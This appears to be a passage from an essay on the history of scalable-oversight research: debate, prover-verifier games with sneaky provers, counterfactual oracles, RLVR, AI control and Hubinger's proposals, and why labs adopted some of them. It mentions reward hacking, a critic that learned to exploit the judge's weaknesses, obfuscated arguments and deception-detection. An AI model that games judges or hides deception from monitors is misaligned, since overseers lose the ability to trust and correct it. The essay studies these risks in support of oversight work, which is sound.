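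The forums therefore contributed reasons to build these games and some ideas for later versions, but little of the mechanism. Even that influence is hard to see in DeepSeek's system. Shao and colleagues cite no work on debate, prover-verifier games or interactive proofs. They describe their verifier as a response to the practical problem that models rewarded for correct final answers had reached the top of answer-based competitions but still could not tell when their own proofs were wrong.

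## Why did laboratories take up some of these ideas and not others?

AI companies mostly took up ideas that improved a reward they already used or that they could run as a separate model beside the main one. Full games between opposing players have been harder to adopt because automatic checks make an opponent unnecessary in much of mathematics and programming, and nobody has yet shown that the games work for most other tasks.

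### When a computer can check the answer

An opponent helps a judge who doesn't have time to check everything. In the dispute over the number of primes up to 1,000, Bob leads the judge to the one number Alice counted wrongly. A computer doesn't need Bob, because it can test all 1,000 numbers in a fraction of a second. RLVR relies on automatic checks of this kind.

Proof checkers like Lean extend this to statements that no amount of calculation could settle, such as claims about infinitely many numbers. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker checks that each step follows from earlier ones. This also solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. The judge of the 100-step argument had time to check only five steps, but Lean checks all 100 and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, even if no debater could have found the mistake.

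The checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. If a definition of "prime" accidentally includes 1, Lean will accept a proof that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, the false total that Alice gave. A person still has to read the definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

Kenton and colleagues write that where known answers exist, a developer "would simply use them directly" instead of relying on a model as judge. Their examples of tasks without such answers are summarising long documents or the records of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and decisions that involve conflicting values. But RLVR wasn't better in every respect. In their experiment, the gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was much larger with RLVR than with a model as judge, and they don't yet know why.

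Researchers can measure debate's benefits most easily on tasks where they know the answers, but those are the tasks where developers need it least. Elasky and colleagues, whose critics helped judges to assess programs and puzzles, describe debate as a targeted tool for tasks with checkable answers and warn that their results may not carry over to fuzzier tasks. A company that wanted to use debate to train a model to write research plans would have to assume that the benefits extend to that work.

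Irving believes that companies already train on fuzzier tasks in a simpler way, by asking a model to judge a model's work. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he thinks they have done this since OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but that he can't be certain because he hasn't worked at a company during that period. This method is RLAIF without an opponent, and he thinks it works for a while but eventually breaks down.

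### What each proposal asks of a training run

A company that uses RLHF or RLAIF already has a main model, a source of judgments and a way to turn those judgments into rewards. The proposals differ greatly in what they add to this setup.

| Proposal | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|
| **Labelling a sample of behaviour** | Almost nothing, since reward models already learn this way |
| **A critic that assists raters** | A second model, trained on raters' opinions of its criticism |
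| **Debate** | A critic that keeps learning during the run, and limits that keep the game balanced |
| **Prover-verifier game** | Known answers, a sneaky prover and a new verifier in each round |
| **Market making** | A forecaster, an arguer and a record of what people believe after hearing every argument |
| **Counterfactual oracle** | Answers that nobody reads, and outcomes to score them against |

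The counterfactual oracle fits machine-learning practice worst. A person comparing two clips of a robot gives feedback within seconds, but an oracle that forecasts next year's profits gets its first reward only after a year. Its operators also have to go without some of the answers they wanted.

Hubinger expected human judges to be the bottleneck for debate. Self-play had produced excellent players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, where the rules determine who wins, but a debate needs a judge to decide. He suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions, but warned that this could create new safety problems. Google DeepMind later used an existing language model as the judge, which removed the shortage of judgments but made their quality the main constraint.

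Training several players together is still difficult. When Kim and Lee reproduced OpenAI's prover-verifier game, training was so slow that they rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped in the fourth round because after eight passes through the data the sneaky prover still couldn't match the helpful prover's scores. Their models also differed from those of OpenAI, which hadn't published the exact sizes.

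Any change to a company's main model is hard to make, whereas filters outside the model are much easier to update. Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team working on the safety of future, more general AI, explained why to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025. Gemini is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking many languages, and a change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly damage something else. Shah said that his team has plenty of ideas but too few people to implement them, and that a company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

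Critics reached users before debate did partly because OpenAI can improve its code reviewer without changing the model that writes the code, while debate training changes the main model. DeepMind's debate runs became stable only with slower learning and word limits for the critic. Shah advises outside researchers to tell companies exactly what to do and why it won't harm the model in other ways. On present evidence, it would be hard to assure a company that debate training won't cause such harm.

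Companies also respond first to problems they can see. If a model is bad at programming, its users notice and the developer fixes it. Irving argues that some known obstacles to scalable oversight don't appear in current models, so companies have had little reason to work on them. He also thinks safer training methods might cost two to ten times as much, which is hard for a company to accept while racing its competitors.

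### Does any released model use debate?

The clearest endorsement of debate from a company is in a safety plan that Google DeepMind (2025) published that April. In the plan, Google DeepMind describes debate as one way for AI systems to help people judge whether an answer is good. It presents debate as part of a strategy for advanced AI and does not say there that any version of Gemini was trained in debate.

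In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues reported what they believed was the first demonstration that debate training at the scale they used reduces reward hacking. They left tasks that lack automatic checks for future work. This suggests that debate was still a research project at Google DeepMind then, although the paper doesn't describe how the company trains its products.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* contains no documented cases of companies using debate to train their main models, but this doesn't show that none do. Companies describe this training only in outline, so one of them could use debate without outsiders knowing. Documenting that a company doesn't use debate would require it to publish its full training procedure or say so directly.

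Shah came closest to describing what Google DeepMind relies on instead. He expects that in the medium term the company will cite AI control to argue that Gemini is safe from misalignment, at least when staff use it internally. AI control means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it might be misaligned. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah stresses that his opinions are his alone.

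When asked which outside research had helped most, he named the work on control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Redwood supplied a useful distinction between trusted and untrusted models, and a way to test how well a monitoring scheme works. So DeepMind was willing to take ideas from outside, but this work improved the monitoring it had always planned to do.

Among released models, DeepSeekMath-V2, whose weights DeepSeek published, has the training method closest to the games in this literature. However, that method did not reward the verifier for defeating the model that wrote the proofs.

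### A small group of people

Debate survived partly because its inventors kept finding jobs where they could work on it. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). By 2021 he had moved to the Alignment Research Center. He said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forums, that he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work.

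Irving recalls that when he joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already designing schemes that broke problems down in ordinary language. That summer, Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF on a language model, but it didn't work. Irving says AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, encouraged the group to continue because it combined explicit search with trained intuition and beat everyone. So he and his colleagues were designing debate for language models they expected but didn't yet have.

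Dario Amodei, the debate paper's third author, now runs Anthropic. Irving says the two of them disagreed as early as 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable, while Irving doubted that this would hold beyond human level. Character training, which tries to give a model good values or rules of conduct, doesn't depend on finding a game in which honesty is the winning strategy. Irving now sees it as one of the main parts of the big companies' safety plans, along with monitoring and some form of models supervising models.

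Irving later worked at Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and then co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working to align superintelligent AI. Other researchers also brought debate from one project to another. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who developed doubly-efficient debate with Irving, co-wrote DeepMind's paper on debate training, as did Shah. Jacob Pfau worked on both the safety case at UK AISI and Arcadia Alignment's experiment with selected answers. Much of the evidence on debate therefore comes from people who know one another and already took the idea seriously.

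Counterfactual oracles had no comparable group of supporters at a company that trained large models. Stuart Armstrong worked on them at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, but interest had faded well before then, since the main paper dates from 2017 and the contest from 2019.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The company published its papers on CriticGPT and prover-verifier games over the next two months. Dissolving the team may have slowed later work on such games, but critic models still reached a product in 2025.

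### Government money

While companies concentrated on experiments, the British government began to fund theory. In *UK AISI Alignment Team*, Hilton (2025) introduced a series of posts on debate and said the team's first goal was to use scalable oversight to train honest AI systems. The team's research agenda proposes involving outsiders by sketching the full argument that a method would make a model safe, looking for gaps in it, and turning each gap into a problem that an existing academic field can work on.

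UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications in its first round and made 60 awards, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund's list of research problems includes practical tests of debate and prover-verifier games. It also includes questions about the judges, such as whether training would improve if it gave more weight to the ratings that people are most confident about.

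The £27 million in awards covers many subjects besides debate. One award went to LawZero for Scientist AI, the closest descendant of the counterfactual oracle. In the funded version, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Another award went to a group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape people's incentives. Their field developed much of the theory behind the design of games for AI, and they will now apply their tools for studying incentives to AI systems.

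Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is one of the fund's backers. Holland and colleagues, who showed how an honest debater can still pass on hidden information, work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

Private funding now exceeds these sums. Resolution has announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. Scalable oversight is one of its six planned areas of work. Irving hopes to automate much of the theory, since computers can check proofs. If that succeeds, RLVR could help repair the theory of debate, although it has made debate itself unnecessary for many tasks.

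### Which forum posts do the papers cite?

Early alignment research often relied on informal writing. Of the 43 references in Hubinger's survey, 18 are to posts on the Alignment Forum or Christiano's blogs. Later machine-learning papers rely much more on formal publications. Holland and colleagues, for example, introduce scalable oversight by citing papers on amplification, reward modelling and debate, starting with the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues.

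Kenton and colleagues also cite that paper. They cite forum posts such as Cotra's proposal for sandwiching experiments and Arcadia's selection experiment, but not Christiano's post on wagers, the posts in which Barnes and Christiano reported the physics debates, or Hubinger's survey. The problem of obfuscated arguments reached the research literature mainly through theoretical papers that tried to solve it.

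What authors cite isn't the same as what influenced them. Shah and Brown-Cohen have worked on these questions for years and must know many of the posts that their paper doesn't cite. Still, a reader who came to the subject through the paper would learn about debate and might never hear of the bets that came before it. Writing an idea up as a paper seems to have made a large difference to who could find it.

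### Hubinger's eleven proposals, six years later

Most of the proposals in Hubinger's 2020 survey combine a way to train a capable model with a way to detect or prevent deception. Five of the eleven have fairly close counterparts in later practice, but in each case developers left out something that Hubinger considered important for safety.

| Proposal | Closest later practice | What is missing |
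|---|---|---|
| **Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools** | RLHF | Human feedback on the models' internal workings, and a rule to halt in unfamiliar situations |
| **Approval-based amplification** | RLAIF | A person who consults the model before judging |
| **Recursive reward modelling** | Critics that assist raters | Training each new model on the ratings that the last one assisted |
| **Debate with transparency tools** | DeepMind's debate training | Cross-examination, and debaters who inspect each other's internals |
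| **STEM AI** | RLVR on mathematics and code | A model that knows nothing about people |

Hubinger's STEM AI, in the last row, is a good example of the pattern. It would be trained only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, so it would lack a detailed model of how people think and be less able to trick them. Today's reasoning models are also trained on mathematics and code, but they start as language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

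Debate lost its safety checks in a similar way. In Hubinger's version, Alice could win by examining Bob's internal workings and showing the judge signs of deception, but in DeepMind's, the players couldn't even read each other's private reasoning. Hubinger had foreseen that developers would have difficulty rewarding debaters for catching deception, because this requires examples of deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create.

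Four of the remaining six proposals depend on amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has that same model's help. Reasoning models now learn to divide up problems on their own, which may have made the person's role seem unnecessary. In another proposal, microscope AI, people would study what a model had learned and make all the decisions themselves. Companies that sell AI agents have little commercial reason to use models this way.

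### Reinvented, too early or unsuited?

Practitioners didn't need the forums for some of the ideas. DeepSeek arrived at its verifier without citing any of this literature, and Wei Dai had pointed out that the counterfactual oracle's training scheme was already familiar as online supervised learning. But reinvention can't explain the work on debate, since people with close links to those who proposed it ran many of the experiments.

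Debate's supporters can more plausibly say that it was proposed too early. In 2018 programs could debate only by revealing pixels, and clear benefits from debate training appeared only in 2024 and 2026. Irving thinks that even current models are too weak for a proper test, because their accuracy falls after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. He may be right, but debate is difficult to refute if every failure can be blamed on the model being too weak.

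Debate may suit ideal players but not systems that learn. Lechner and colleagues point out that there has been very little theoretical work on learning in debate. Two earlier models treat debate as a repeated game with known payoffs and assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct. Real debaters have to discover what persuades the judge, and can find the judge's weaknesses in the process, as Bob did before DeepMind limited the length of his critiques. Irving says that the problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution. He expects it to threaten any method in which models help to supervise models, including amplification and Constitutional AI.

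These last two explanations lead to different predictions. If debate was simply proposed too early, players should need fewer restrictions as models and judges improve. If it is unsuited to learning systems, stronger critics should need tighter restrictions. The best available hint comes from DeepMind's test of word limits. When Bob could use 150 words, he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy held steady. The team tested this with only one pair of models, so a stronger critic and a stronger judge might behave differently.
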